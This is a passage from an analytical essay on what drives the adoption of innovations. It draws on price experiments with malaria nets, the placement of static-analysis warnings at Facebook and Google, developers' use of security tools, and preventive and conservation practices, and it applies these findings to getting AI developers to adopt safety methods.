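Albarracin and colleagues report how well each of 13 determinants predicts behaviour and how effective interventions that target it are. The two rankings correlate at only about 0.2, so the strongest predictors are often not the best things to change. For example, interventions that target access are the most effective even though access is one of the weakest predictors, while emotions are a poor target despite predicting behaviour well.

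The two columns measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that most of the correlations are not causal. Under the usual conversion formula, the odds ratio for a correlation compares people about two standard deviations apart on the determinant, and few interventions move people that far. Suppose attitudes were fully causal and a campaign improved them by 0.7 standard deviations. That is 35 percent of the distance, so the expected odds ratio would be 3.91 to the power of 0.35, or about 1.6, which is close to the 1.69 that interventions on attitudes achieve. Much of the gap could therefore arise because attitudes are hard to change.

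The intervention results give little support to Weigel and colleagues' advice to improve employees' attitudes instead of simplifying a system. Teaching people about a behaviour had almost no effect, and improving their attitudes had less effect than building their skills or improving their access.

But these determinants are not Rogers's attributes, and some of the categories are very broad. Access interventions include taxes on alcohol, which had an odds ratio of 5.92, and small loans, which had no effect on women's control over household spending. These measures are so different that their average poorly predicts the effect of any one of them. Albarracin and colleagues also assume that an intervention changes the determinant it targets, but telling people that their neighbours save energy may improve their attitude to saving it as well.

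*How Effective are Behavior Change Interventions* pooled 123 interventions based on Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, reported in 82 papers. The interventions changed behaviour by 0.50 standard deviations on average, equivalent to an odds ratio of about 2.5. Their effects on beliefs, attitudes, norms, perceived control and intentions ranged from 0.14 to 0.68. Interventions conducted with groups or in public worked better than those conducted with individuals or in private.

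This is better evidence that such factors affect behaviour than the correlations from organisations. But many programmes target attitudes, norms and control together, so we can't tell from the average how much each contributes. The programmes also change behaviour more than the theory predicts. Armitage and Conner found a correlation of 0.47 between intention and behaviour. If the programmes worked only by changing intention, even a shift of 0.68 in intention should change behaviour by only about 0.32. They may also have worked in other ways, such as by helping people to plan, or participants may have exaggerated how much they had changed.

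Many of these programmes tried to change people's views of a behaviour that stayed the same, such as exercising or eating fruit. A designer usually changes the product instead, hoping that people will then see it differently.

### A randomised trial of price

*Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products* (Dupas, 2014) tested the effect of changing an innovation's price. The product was the Olyset, a new mosquito net treated with long-lasting insecticide, which was more comfortable and durable than older nets. In six rural areas of western Kenya, 1,120 households each received a voucher for one net. Each voucher had a randomly assigned price, from zero to $3.80, or about twice the daily wage for casual farm work. Households had three months to redeem the voucher at a local shop and could not get the net any other way.

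The shops recorded every sale, and fieldworkers later made unannounced visits to check whether the nets were hanging over the beds. Neither measure relied on people's own reports.

| Price | Households that bought the net |
|---|---|
| Free | 98% |
| $0.60 | 70% |
| $1.40 | 55% |
| Just above $1.50 | about 30% |
| $3.80 | 7% |

People who had paid more were no more likely to use their nets, so the differences in purchases led to similar differences in use. After a year, about 90 percent of the households offered a free net had one and said they used it, compared with fewer than 10 percent of those offered one for $3.80.

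Offering the net for $0.75 or less, instead of a higher price, raised the share who bought it from 34 to about 73 percent. That effect corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36, close to the average for relative advantage in the meta-analyses. The correlation explains only 13 percent of the variance, yet adoption more than doubled. A moderate correlation can therefore matter a great deal in practice if it is causal.

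In contrast, Blut and colleagues found an average correlation of only −0.12 between perceived cost and the intention to use a technology. Kenyan farm households and computer users are very different groups, but the difference in method probably also contributes to the difference in results, because people in a typical survey face about the same price.

Other experiments confirm that price affects adoption. When a school deworming programme in Kenya introduced a small fee, coverage fell from 75 to 19 percent. *Price subsidies increase the use of private sector ACTs*, a review of malaria drug subsidies, includes four experiments with unsubsidised comparison groups. In all four, the subsidy significantly increased the share of people who received or bought the drugs. *Prices, peers, and perceptions (P3)* describes a field experiment in Bangladesh in which only 5 percent of households bought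 an improved cookstove at full price and demand was very sensitive to discounts.

But a lower price does not always increase use. In a Zambian experiment that Dupas describes, raising the price of a water disinfectant reduced the share of households that bought it from 80 to 50 percent, yet about 30 percent used it at either price. Making a software tool free may likewise increase installations without increasing regular use.

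### Which attributes have causal evidence

The causal evidence on *relative advantage* comes from experiments on price, so it covers only the attribute's economic side. The evidence on how adoption responds to better performance or greater prestige is correlational. The households in the experiments were also poor, so the size of the effect can't be assumed to hold for software companies. Many developer tools are free, and their users mainly give up time rather than money.

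There is weak causal evidence for *trialability*. A year after the first offer, Dupas gave every household in four of the six areas a second voucher to buy a net for $2.30. Among households whose first price had been above $0.75, 14 percent bought one. The share was about 7 percentage points higher among households first offered a lower price (95 percent confidence interval −1 to 15).

A cheap first net seems to have let people learn what the net was like. Of those who had bought one, 90 percent considered it better than their earlier nets. The share who mentioned its protection against illness rose from 26 percent after two months to 40 percent after a year. The 7-point difference may also understate the effect on how much people valued the net, because most households with a cheap first offer already owned an Olyset and were deciding whether to buy another, while most of the others were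 still deciding on their first.

Still, this is not quite a trial in Rogers's sense. The households owned their nets, and Dupas varied the price of the first net, not whether people could test one before buying. The result suggests that using a good product obtained at a low price can increase later demand for it. Experience with a disappointing product could reduce later demand.

The evidence on *observability* is indirect, because the experiment did not test whether making a product's results more visible increases adoption. Prices were random, so some households happened to have more neighbours with cheap offers. A household was 22 percentage points more likely to buy the net if all the participating neighbours within 500 metres had a cheap offer than if none did. In practice about a quarter of these neighbours had one, which corresponds to a rise of about 6 points. Neighbours' adoption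 evidently influenced households, but they may have heard about the net in conversation without ever seeing it.

A year later, households with more subsidised neighbours appeared less likely to buy a second net, although that estimate is uncertain. Dupas suggests that the neighbours' nets had reduced malaria in the area, so households had less need for more protection. If so, when a product also protects people who don't use it, its spread can give them less reason to adopt it.

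The evidence for *compatibility* is correlational, since none of these experiments changed it. The hospital study is stronger than most surveys because its index came from staff specialties in 1976, before most of the decisions. But hospitals with more suitable specialists probably also had more patients who needed the device, and that alone could explain their progress.

The direct evidence on *complexity* is correlational too, but some experiments have tested related changes. Training people in the skills for a behaviour had one of the larger effects in Albarracin and colleagues' review. Making the desired choice the default, as some countries do with organ donation, also had a fairly large effect (0.68 standard deviations). Training makes people more capable and a default saves them a step, but neither makes the innovation itself easier to understand. Software companies have come closer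 to testing the effect of complexity by changing how developers encounter code-checking tools.

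## Software developers as adopters

Developers are the people who would have to use an AI safety method, and software companies have long tried to get them to use tools and procedures that catch mistakes. Facebook's developers at first ignored warnings from Infer, a code-checking tool, when the warnings arrived on an overnight list, but they fixed most of the problems once the warnings appeared during code review.

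### Facebook's change of delivery

Infer is a static analysis tool, so it looks for faults in source code without running the program. It can find a line that could crash an app because a value it needs is missing. At first, Facebook ran Infer every night on all the code of its Android app. The Infer team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20 percent of Infer's warnings were false alarms.

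The team then had Infer check each code change when a developer submitted it for review. Infer posted its warnings as comments in the review tool, where colleagues were already discussing the change. Developers fixed over 70 percent of the problems, even though the analysis and its rate of false alarms had not changed.

The small number of overnight warnings can't explain the difference. If developers had a 70 percent chance of fixing each of 20 problems, they would fix two or fewer less than one time in a million.

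This is strong evidence on compatibility because Facebook changed how well the warnings fitted developers' work and then counted the fixes developers made, rather than relying on anyone's memory or honesty. Both conditions used the same tool, so better fault-finding can't explain the rise in fixes. Comparing two ways of presenting one tool is also much closer to the choice a designer faces than what a typical survey compares.

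Facebook's developers were less surprised than the team, explaining that a warning about unrelated code forces them to put aside the problem they are working on and recall another one. During review, they already have the relevant code in mind. A warning during review also tends to reach the right person, because whoever wrote the change probably introduced the fault. When warnings arrive in an overnight list, that person may be hard to identify or may have left the company.

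Fitting Infer into code review also took technical work. Infer needed more than an hour to check a whole app, and by then the review might be over. The team therefore had it analyse only the code a change affected, and aimed for an average of 15 to 20 minutes.

But Facebook changed more than compatibility:

- The overnight list covered the whole app, while the review comments covered only faults that the new change had introduced. Developers may have seen less need to fix old code that seemed to work.
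- Fixing a fault takes less effort when the code is already open, so the relative advantage of acting on a warning also rose.
- Reviewers could see the comments, which may have made developers less willing to ignore them.

Facebook didn't assign developers to the two arrangements at random, and the people reporting the result had built the tool. The comparison supports moving warnings into code review, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from better fit. Facebook had also already decided to run Infer, so the comparison measures use after adoption.

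Developers responded differently to a check that Facebook later added in the same place for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one changes it. They fixed about half of the races it reported, although they said they valued the warnings because such faults are hard to track down.

That check also shows the importance of relative advantage. Engineers working on the Android app wanted the app to do several things at once, which risked creating data races in hundreds of components. They heard about the unfinished check and asked for it. The team building it had planned to spend another year on a tool that could prove code free of data races, but instead built a simpler one that was ready when the engineers needed it. Developers made over 2,500 fixes in response to its reports in the year to March 2018.

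A separate list of warnings can work for people whose job is to read it. Facebook's security engineers use Zoncolan, a tool that traces whether data from an attacker could reach sensitive parts of the website's code. They see all its alarms on a dashboard and sort them by project or type. Only about a third of its alarm categories are active in code review, where the most reliable alarms go straight to the developer as comments and less certain ones go to a security engineer on call.

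In six months, Zoncolan found 211 severe problems during code review and 122 in existing code. Overall, people acted on about 80 percent of its reports. A dashboard evidently suits security engineers better than app developers, so a designer has to know who will receive a warning before deciding where to show it.

### How Google counts false alarms

Google judges static analysis warnings by how developers respond to them. Its book chapter on static analysis, available on the Abseil website, defines an "effective false positive" as a warning after which developers take no positive action. This includes correct warnings that developers misunderstand or consider unimportant, but excludes incorrect warnings that still lead them to improve the code.

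By that definition, nearly all the overnight warnings that Facebook's team assigned were false positives, even though the team thought that over 80 percent of Infer's warnings were correct. Showing the warnings during code review instead cut that share to under 30 percent without making the analysis more accurate. A team that measured only technical accuracy would have missed both the failure and the improvement.

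According to Reid in *Lessons from building static analysis tools at Google*, the company requires warnings in code review to be understandable and easy to fix, and fewer than 10 percent may be effective false positives. Checks that interrupt developers while they are still writing or debugging must produce no effective false positives and must cover only correctness, because developers often break style rules temporarily at that stage.

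These rules address both complexity and compatibility. Google based them on long experience with a very large codebase but didn't compare them with a looser set, so its experience doesn't show that 10 percent is the right limit. Facebook tolerates more false alarms for serious security problems than for matters of style, because missing a security problem does more harm.

The two companies also differ on how deep the analysis should be. Reid notes that Google found it hard to justify deeper analysis while simple checks still found plenty of bugs. At Facebook, more than half of the fixes in some categories in 2017 were for faults that spanned several procedures, which simple checks would have missed. Warnings produced by complex analysis can still be simple for developers to act on.

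### Following a prescribed method

A development method changes more of a developer's work than a warning does, because it prescribes how to plan, write and test software. Riemenschneider, Hardgrave and Davis (2002) studied a large American company that was introducing its first company-wide method. According to *Resistance Is Futile*, the University of Arkansas' announcement of the results, the company had designed the method for its own use and previously had no prescribed process.

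The 128 developers in the study attended a presentation and trained with the method for six weeks. They then received a written instruction to start using it. Six weeks later they filled in a questionnaire about their perceptions of the method and their intention to use it.

The researchers tested five existing models of technology use, including the technology acceptance model, Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour and the attributes that Moore and Benbasat had measured. Suominen's Finnish master's thesis, *Prosessien kehittäminen ja käyttöaikomus* (2010), summarises the results. Usefulness, compatibility, social pressure and voluntariness were the important factors. Ease of use had no significant effect, and neither did developers' confidence that they had the skills and resources to follow the method. None of the five models included all four important factors.

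The university's announcement also refers to four factors but lists five, probably adding complexity by mistake. *Investigating Determinants of Software Developers' Intentions to Follow Methodologies* (Hardgrave, Davis and Riemenschneider, 2003) reports the same four as Suominen. Usefulness, compatibility and social pressure each had a direct effect on intentions in addition to that of the company's mandate, whose direct effect was the weakest of the four. The 2003 paper is probably not independent confirmation, because Weigel and colleagues give its sample size as 128, the same as in 2002.

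In the 2003 study, developers who found the method easier were much more likely to intend to follow it. Weigel and colleagues' table gives the study's correlations with intention as −0.56 for complexity, 0.63 for usefulness and 0.73 for compatibility. Overlap with the other predictors could explain why ease of use wasn't significant alongside them.

Suppose usefulness and compatibility correlated with each other at 0.6. In a regression on those two alone, their weights would be 0.30 and 0.55. If ease of use correlated at 0.66 with each of them, they would account for its entire correlation with intention:

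0.66 × (0.30 + 0.55) = 0.56

The overlap could arise because developers see a difficult method as less useful and a poorer fit. Simplifying the method would then still increase adoption, even though ease of use would have no direct effect.

The survey could also have missed a modest direct effect of ease of use. If the model explained 60 percent of the variance in intentions, and the other predictors accounted for half of the variance in ease of use, then with 128 people the standard error of the weight for ease of use would be about 0.08. A true weight of 0.18, the size that complexity had in the organisational data, would then be non-significant about 40 percent of the time.

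The survey also can't show what would have happened without the mandate, because all the developers had received the same instruction. Hardgrave and colleagues conclude that a mandate is not enough to guarantee sustained use. That is plausible, but they measured intentions after six weeks, not use over a longer period.

Hardgrave suggested that developers might resist a method that makes their company more productive in the long run but doesn't help them individually in the short run. If the company pays people for their individual output, following the method may cost them money. Umarji and Seaman (2005), in *Predicting Acceptance of Software Process Improvement*, argue that the burdens of improving how a company develops software are immediate, while many of the rewards are distant and hard to measure. Developers may also fear that managers will use the data collected to judge them. A method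 can therefore have a relative advantage for the company while putting the developers who use it at a disadvantage.

Other surveys of development methods agree that usefulness matters but differ on some other attributes. Huisman examined 14 factors in *Factors that affect the use and acceptance of systems development methodologies* and found significant effects for relative advantage, compatibility and trialability. Experience and support from managers and peers also mattered. *Explaining Developer Attitude Toward Using Formalized Commercial Methodologies* reports that 120 developers had better attitudes to methods they considered useful, easy to use and consistent with how they liked to work.

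Hardgrave and Johnson, in *Toward an information systems development acceptance model*, surveyed 150 experienced developers about object-oriented development, which organises a program around units that combine data with the operations on them. Their model, which included usefulness, social pressure and perceived control, explained more than 60 percent of the variance in acceptance. Perceived control had no significant effect in the 2002 study, but the company in that study had given everyone six weeks of training, so its developers may have differed less in whether they felt able to follow the method.

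The 60 percent is far above the 22 percent that three attributes explained in the organisational data. But the model also includes social pressure and control, and its predictors and outcome came from the same survey, which can inflate the figure.

Suominen's own study is unusual because it measured opinions before and after a trial. A team at Descom, a Finnish software company, tried Scrum, a process for developing software when requirements keep changing, for ten months. The team's intention to use Scrum increased over that period. This fits the idea that trials help adoption, but the team also received training and its membership changed. Respondents had to give their names, and Suominen worked for the company, so some may have been reluctant to criticise Scrum.

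### Correlations for six software practices

The table shows the six studies with the clearest data on the attributes from among the other studies of software practices in Weigel and colleagues' meta-analysis. Software patterns are standard solutions to common design problems, and computer-aided software engineering tools automate parts of designing and writing software. The averages in the last row, weighted by sample size, are not in their paper.

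| Practice | Sample size | Relative advantage | Compatibility | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-based programming environment | 71 | 0.52 | 0.51 | −0.43 |
| Object-oriented technology | 220 | 0.14 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Object-oriented technology | 154 | | | −0.07 |
| Prescribed development method | 128 | 0.63 | 0.73 | −0.56 |
| Software patterns | 130 | 0.44 | 0.35 | −0.27 |
| Computer-aided engineering tools | 90 | 0.66 | 0.08 | −0.21 |
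| Weighted average | | 0.41 | 0.26 | −0.24 |

For compatibility, the calculation is:

(71 × 0.51 − 220 × 0.07 + 128 × 0.73 + 130 × 0.35 + 90 × 0.08) / 639 = 0.26

The calculation assumes that each study's correlations are in the same order as the attributes in Weigel and colleagues' table. Complexity is fairly easy to identify because its correlation is negative, but it is less certain which correlation belongs to relative advantage and which to compatibility.

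The averages for relative advantage and complexity are close to those for information technology in general (0.42 and −0.28). Compatibility looks weaker than its general average of 0.43, but that depends on one study. The survey of 220 people supplies about a third of the sample, and without it the average for compatibility rises to 0.44. The approximate 95 percent confidence intervals are also wide:

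- relative advantage: 0.23 to 0.60
- compatibility: −0.01 to 0.53
- complexity: −0.38 to −0.09

There are too few data to show whether developers differ from other adopters. Only the study of software patterns covers trialability (correlation 0.20) and observability (0.40).

In an early study of AI tools for software engineering, compatibility with existing workflows was the main influence on adoption. Usefulness and social factors mattered less than the researchers had expected. They developed their model of adoption by questioning 100 software engineers, then tested it on data from 183. The 2003 study of a prescribed method also found a high correlation for compatibility.

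Usefulness may still have mattered more than it appeared to, since engineers may consider a tool less useful if it doesn't fit their workflow. The result also comes from early in the tools' spread, when most workflows predated them. Compatibility with those workflows may matter less as teams reorganise their work around AI.

### Who uses security tools

Software developers may not use a tool even when it is free and useful. In 1991 a programmer introduced a security flaw into the X server, part of a widely used system for displaying windows on a screen. The flaw remained for about 23 years, until developers found it with a free static analysis tool. Other tools could have found it earlier.

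In *Quantifying Developers’ Adoption of Security Tools*, Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues use this case to introduce their survey of developers at 14 companies and on five mailing lists. They adapted Moore and Benbasat's questionnaire and added statements based on 42 earlier interviews. For each statement, they estimated how much the odds of using security tools rose with each additional point of agreement on a five-point scale. The table gives a selection of these estimates.

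| Statement, in short | What it measures | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| I have seen what others do with security tools | Observability | 4.46 |
| My superiors expect me to use them | Company policy | 4.37 |
| They are cost-effective | Relative advantage | 3.95 |
| They make my job easier | Relative advantage | 3.62 |
| I know how to try them out | Trialability | 3.18 |
| People who use them have more prestige | Image | 3.16 |
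| They present results understandably | Low complexity | 1.96 |
| Security is very important for my software | Concern about security | 1.49 |

Suppose 30 percent of developers who are neutral about a statement use security tools. Among those who agree with it, the share would be 66 percent with an odds ratio of 4.46, but only 39 percent with an odds ratio of 1.49. Witschey and colleagues therefore suggest that making developers more concerned about security may increase adoption less than other measures would.

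The figure for observability is surprisingly high, given that many researchers leave this attribute out, but the way Witschey and colleagues recruited respondents probably inflated it. Their first sample, from the companies, had 64 users of security tools and 130 non-users. To find more users, they recruited a second sample of 59 users and two non-users from mailing lists about such tools. Nearly half of all the users therefore came from these lists, whose members are likely to have seen what others do with the tools, whether or not this led them to adopt one.

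Some of the 61 responses in the second sample may also be false, as Witschey and colleagues acknowledge. They had offered gift cards and found signs that software had filled in many of the questionnaires, so they removed 313 others that took less than five minutes.

Another reason for caution is that some users may have tended to agree with statements regardless of their content. Users agreed more than non-users with 38 of the 39 statements in the final analysis, including that security tools are complex internally and that security is best emphasised mainly in the last stage of testing, an odd view for people who use such tools throughout development. This tendency can't explain all the results, because users were *less* likely than non-users to agree that security tools are not very visible in their organisation.

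Witschey and colleagues also put all 39 statements into one model and removed those that added little. Having seen others use the tools was still the strongest predictor among the statements, with an odds ratio of 3.69. The belief that the tools make the job easier came second (2.91). Training in software security and hearing about tools from managers also remained significant. Neither of the two statements about complexity stayed in the model.

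Another strong predictor in the model is partly circular. Developers whose software went through security tools during building or testing were more likely to count as users (2.67), but the question about use already classed people as frequent users if tools automatically checked their code when they built it.

In the model, developers who found it easy to observe others using the tools were, strangely, less likely to be users (odds ratio 0.34), although the same statement predicted higher use when tested alone (odds ratio 3.36). Each company developer had answered only some of the questions, and Witschey and colleagues had replaced the missing answers with the median. When they tested the two observability statements together using only actual answers, the negative effect was no longer significant, so it does not justify making a tool less visible.

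Developers who start using a scanner may then notice who else has one, so adoption could also explain the link with observability. Witschey and colleagues suggest making tools more visible through demonstrations by developers and pair programming, in which two developers work together on the same code. A company could test whether visibility increases adoption by holding demonstrations for a random half of its teams and comparing later use.

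The survey adds little on compatibility because none of the 39 statements is classed under that attribute. So it can't show whether the placement of warnings, which made a large difference at Facebook, matters more or less than observability.

The earlier interviews help explain the role of complexity and trialability. One developer had not used a security tool because its interface made simple tasks "a nightmare", and others said installing and configuring a tool took more time than it was worth. Johnson and colleagues' 2013 study of why developers don't use static analysis tools also found usability and technical problems. These obstacles may matter more than the survey's odds ratios for complexity suggest, because people who have never used a tool may not know how hard it is to use.

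All the interviewed developers whose employers required security tools said they used them. The mandate in Hardgrave and colleagues' study had a weak effect, but complying with it took more effort. A company can run a scanner automatically whenever developers build their code, whereas developers have to keep following a method themselves. Developers may still ignore the scanner's results, as they did with Facebook's overnight list.

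## Innovations whose benefit is an event that does not happen

A security tool works when an attack fails or never starts, so its users may see no result from the time they spent on it. *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002) discusses innovations like this, which people adopt now to avoid an unwanted condition later. Vaccines, seat belts and flood insurance are examples. Rogers argues that preventive innovations spread slowly, partly because the reward for adopting them comes late.

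The benefit of a preventive innovation is uncertain as well as delayed. *Preventive Adoption of Information Security Behaviors* (Wynn, Williams and colleagues, 2012) points out that nobody can be sure the bad event would ever have happened. The money, effort or change of habits that prevention requires is certain and immediate, and may be nearly as great a burden as the loss it is meant to prevent. *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations* (Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen, 2023) calls the outcome of successful prevention a non-event.

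Rogers notes that the British Navy resisted measures against scurvy for years while readily accepting new ships and guns. Captain Lancaster could see the effect of lemon juice because the crews of three other ships went without it. A captain who gave it to everyone could have compared his healthy crew only with crews on past voyages.

### A worthwhile measure that looks useless

Suppose 100 firms each pay $1,000 a year for a measure that cuts their yearly risk of a serious incident from 2 percent to 1 percent. An incident costs a firm $200,000. Each firm's expected saving per year is:

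(0.02 − 0.01) × $200,000 = $2,000

That is twice the price. Together the firms pay $100,000 a year and avoid, on average, one incident that would have cost $200,000.

But in an average year, 98 of the 100 firms would have had no incident anyway. One firm avoids an incident because of the measure, but it can't tell that it differs from those 98. The remaining firm has an incident despite the measure, so the only firm with a visible result has reason to think the measure failed.

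Waiting longer doesn't make the benefit much easier to see. After ten years, about 82 percent of firms without the measure would still have had no incident, compared with 90 percent of firms with it. Most firms with the measure will have paid $10,000 by then without seeing any difference.

Comparing results with other firms is also unreliable. In about 39 percent of years, 100 firms with the measure would have at least as many incidents as 100 firms without it. A researcher would need about 2,300 firms in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in one year at the usual 5 percent threshold. If the measure instead cut the risk from 60 to 30 percent, about 40 firms in each group would be enough. Successful prevention is therefore hard to see mainly when the event is rare. Malaria is common in western Kenya, which may be why more of the households in Dupas's experiment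 mentioned their nets' protection against illness after a year of use.

Delay reduces the value of the measure further. If the $2,000 saving arrived ten years after the payment, a firm that discounts the future by 10 percent a year would value it at about $770 today, less than the price.

### How prevention changes the five attributes

Kuperstein Blasco's doctoral dissertation, *Exploring the Preventive Quality of Innovations in Adoption and Adoption Intention* (2023), reviews how each of Rogers's attributes applies to preventive innovations. Relative advantage is often hard to convey, but earlier studies found that people saw a large advantage in vaccines against the human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, and in ways of saving water.

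Some preventive innovations, such as seat belts, allow no trial because people cannot use them partially. Others allow one, such as antivirus software that is free for 30 days. That trial will show whether the program slows down the computer, but probably not whether it would stop an attack. A trial of a preventive product therefore tests the burden much better than the benefit. It may still help adoption if people had expected a greater burden.

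Observability also has two parts here. Neighbours can see solar panels on a roof, and may talk about them, but they can't see the emissions the panels avoid. Moore and Benbasat's separate scales for visibility and result demonstrability are useful because a preventive innovation can score high on the first and low on the second.

An innovation can be easy to use even when the reason for using it is hard to understand. Boiling water is easy, but in Rogers's account, one housewife in Los Molinas asked the health worker how germs could survive in water that would drown a person, and how something too small to see could hurt an adult. Making an innovation easier to use does not make the reason for it easier to understand.

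An innovation that prevents harm can have low compatibility because people aren't used to thinking about the danger. Most people began wearing seat belts only after decades of safety campaigns.

Rogers proposed strategies for spreading ideas that prevent addiction. He derived them from the general theory of diffusion, so they are predictions about what should work, and deriving them this way does not show that they do.

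### Surveys of preventive innovations

Health psychologists divide the advantage of a preventive measure into smaller judgements, and researchers on computer security have borrowed the scheme. Susceptibility is how likely the bad event seems, severity is how much harm it would do, and response efficacy is how well the measure would work. Treated as numbers, they combine with the cost as follows:

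net benefit = susceptibility × response efficacy × severity − cost

In the example above, this is 0.02 × 0.5 × $200,000 − $1,000 = $1,000 a year. People don't do this calculation, but it suggests why warnings about terrible consequences may fail. If someone thinks the event won't happen to them, susceptibility is close to zero, and even very high severity adds little.

The survey results are mixed. In the security research that Wynn and colleagues reviewed, susceptibility was significant in six of the nine studies that measured it. In meta-analyses of health behaviour, severity was among the predictors least often found significant, although security researchers have generally found that it matters. Wynn and colleagues' own survey of 256 computer users linked intentions to beliefs about the threat, the preventive action and the users' own abilities, but it did not record what the users later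 did.

Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen tested prevention as a sixth attribute alongside Rogers's five. They surveyed 284 people through the website of a Finnish electricity company about renting a panel in a solar park or choosing a solar electricity contract. They measured "preventive quality" by asking how far solar power lowers emissions and helps prevent climate change. They expected people who gave high ratings to be less willing to adopt, but found the reverse. With all six attributes in one model, the coefficients were 0.217 for preventive quality and 0.177 for relative advantage. The other four attributes had no significant effect.

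The simple correlations allow a comparison with the averages for information technology from Weigel and colleagues.

| Attribute | Correlation with intention, solar power | Average correlation, information technology |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive quality | 0.40 | |
| Relative advantage | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Compatibility | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Observability | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Trialability | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Complexity | 0.11 | −0.28 |

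The correlations for relative advantage, compatibility and observability look similar to the usual ones. The correlation for trialability is weaker, and the one for complexity has the unexpected sign, although it is not clearly different from zero. Customers had no equipment to buy or install, so complexity may have had little chance to matter. With 284 respondents, each correlation could easily be off by 0.1.

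This result doesn't contradict Rogers, who claims that preventive innovations spread more slowly than others. A survey about one innovation can't test that claim. The scale also measured whether people believed solar power works as prevention, which is a belief about its benefit. People who trust a vaccine are more likely to want it, even if vaccines in general spread slowly.

The survey also does not show that prevention matters more than relative advantage, because the gap between the two coefficients is smaller than the standard error of either. The respondents chose to answer the survey on an energy company's website, and the solar contract had a basic fee of only about €4 a month.

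### Conservation practices on American farms

A farmer who plants a cover crop to hold the soil between harvests pays for the seed and labor. The farm may keep more of its soil, but some of the benefit goes to people downstream, who get cleaner water. *Adoption of agricultural conservation practices in the United States* (Prokopy, Floress and colleagues, 2019) reviews 93 quantitative studies of such practices from 1982 to 2017. It excludes studies that measured only willingness to adopt, so it does not count intentions that people never carried out.

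The main analysis counts 5,417 statistical results from 92 of the studies. Of these, 76 percent were not significant, 17 percent significant and positive, and 7 percent significant and negative. The table shows some of the factors most relevant to the benefit and who receives it. The last column covers only results with enough reported data to determine the sign.

| Factor | Studies | Significant, as expected | Significant, opposite | Expected sign |
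|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer expects higher yield | 5 | 28% | 0% | 90% |
| Land is vulnerable, for example to erosion | 29 | 27% | 7% | 82% |
| Farmer knows of the practice or programme | 8 | 22% | 3% | 79% |
| Farmer uses a closely related practice | 10 | 26% | 0% | 73% |
| Farmer identifies as a steward or has similar non-financial motives | 12 | 24% | 2% | 67% |
| Positive attitude to the practice or programme | 28 | 26% | 11% | 63% |
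| Positive attitude to the environment | 11 | 10% | 1% | 61% |
| Awareness of farming's effects on the environment | 5 | 11% | 7% | 52% |

Among these factors, the results were most consistent in sign where the farmer stood to gain. Expecting a higher yield had the predicted sign in 90 percent of results, whereas awareness of farming's environmental harm had it in about half. The results for vulnerable land are harder to interpret because erosion there can hurt both the farmer and the people downstream.

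Farmers who saw themselves as stewards of the land, or had other non-financial motives, also adopted conservation practices somewhat more often. *A meta-analysis of agricultural conservation intentions, behaviors, and practices* (Lu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2022) found that a stewardship identity mattered more for permanent practices than for operational ones.

The percentages are based on fewer studies than results, because a study that examines ten practices can contribute ten results for the same factor. All 249 results on awareness of farming's effects come from five studies, as do the 29 on expected yield. Prokopy and colleagues calculated confidence intervals as if every result were independent, which makes the intervals too narrow. The interval for expected yield, 74 to 96 percent, should be much wider.

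Attitude to a conservation practice had a significant positive association with adoption in just 26 percent of results, which is surprisingly low. In the meta-analyses of other innovations, attitude correlated with adoption at about 0.53. Small samples can't explain the difference, because a correlation of that size would be significant in about 98 percent of studies with only 50 respondents each.

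One possible explanation is that liking a practice has less effect on adoption when other people receive much of the benefit. But many of the farm results come from models with several other predictors, which can absorb part of the effect of attitude. The attitude category also includes attitudes to similar practices, not only the one under study, which may help explain why 11 percent of the results were significantly negative. Such results would be very rare if attitude had the same positive effect everywhere.

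Lu and colleagues report that consistent predictors of conservation behaviour remain hard to find because farms and farmers' values differ so much. Ranjan, Prokopy and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesizing Conservation Motivations and Barriers*, reviewed qualitative studies and found that farmers often saw adoption itself as a risk, which helps explain some of their reluctance. For example, a practice that protects people downstream might reduce the farmer's harvest.

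### When other people receive the benefit

A benefit to others adds to perceived relative advantage only if the adopter cares about it. Suppose that in the earlier example the firm bears only a quarter of the cost of an incident and its customers bear the rest. The firm's expected saving falls from $2,000 to $500 a year, which is half the price of the measure, although the firm and its customers together would still gain a net $1,000. A firm that declines may already understand the measure, in which case explaining it better won't help unless the firm comes to care more about its customers' losses. A lower price or a subsidy might help.

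A questionnaire can hide who benefits from an innovation. A farmer may agree that a practice is beneficial while thinking of the river rather than the farm, and a researcher would record that answer as relative advantage. Wynn and colleagues avoid a similar confusion by asking separately how badly a security failure would hurt the employee and the organisation. Surveys of preventive innovations could likewise ask separately about benefits to the adopter and to others.

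Complexity and poor compatibility should still discourage adoption, because the adopter bears those burdens no matter who benefits. They may even matter more when the adopter expects only a small net gain. Another $200 of staff time would wipe out the gain from a $400 measure expected to save the firm $500, but a $1,000 measure expected to save it $2,000 would still be worthwhile.

The farm review can't confirm this because none of its categories measures complexity, trialability or observability. Its closest measure to compatibility is the use of related practices, which may only identify farmers who are keen on conservation. The results on cost don't clearly support the argument either. Higher input prices went with significantly less adoption in 16 results and significantly more in 14. Prokopy and colleagues had expected farms with more available labour to adopt more, but these farms adopted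 significantly less in 27 results and significantly more in 13. But these measures describe the farm's general costs and workforce, not what the practice requires.

The review also has no comparison group of ordinary farm practices. To test whether the usual attributes predict adoption here too, researchers would need to study many practices, estimate how much of each one's benefit stays on the farm, and check whether the effects of the attributes change with that share.

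With many AI safety methods, the benefit comes late, success is invisible, and people other than the developer receive most of the benefit. The farm studies provide evidence on the last of these attributes, using data on actual adoption. Delay is common among preventive innovations, but neither the farm review nor the solar survey isolates its effect. The argument that invisible success affects adoption rests mostly on arithmetic, because neither source measured whether adopters could tell what they had prevented.

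Solar power comes closest to combining all three, because one household's effect on the climate is delayed, imperceptible and shared with everyone. But Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen suggest that customers may feel the benefit at once, since they know their electricity is now renewable.

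## Designing a safety method that AI developers will use

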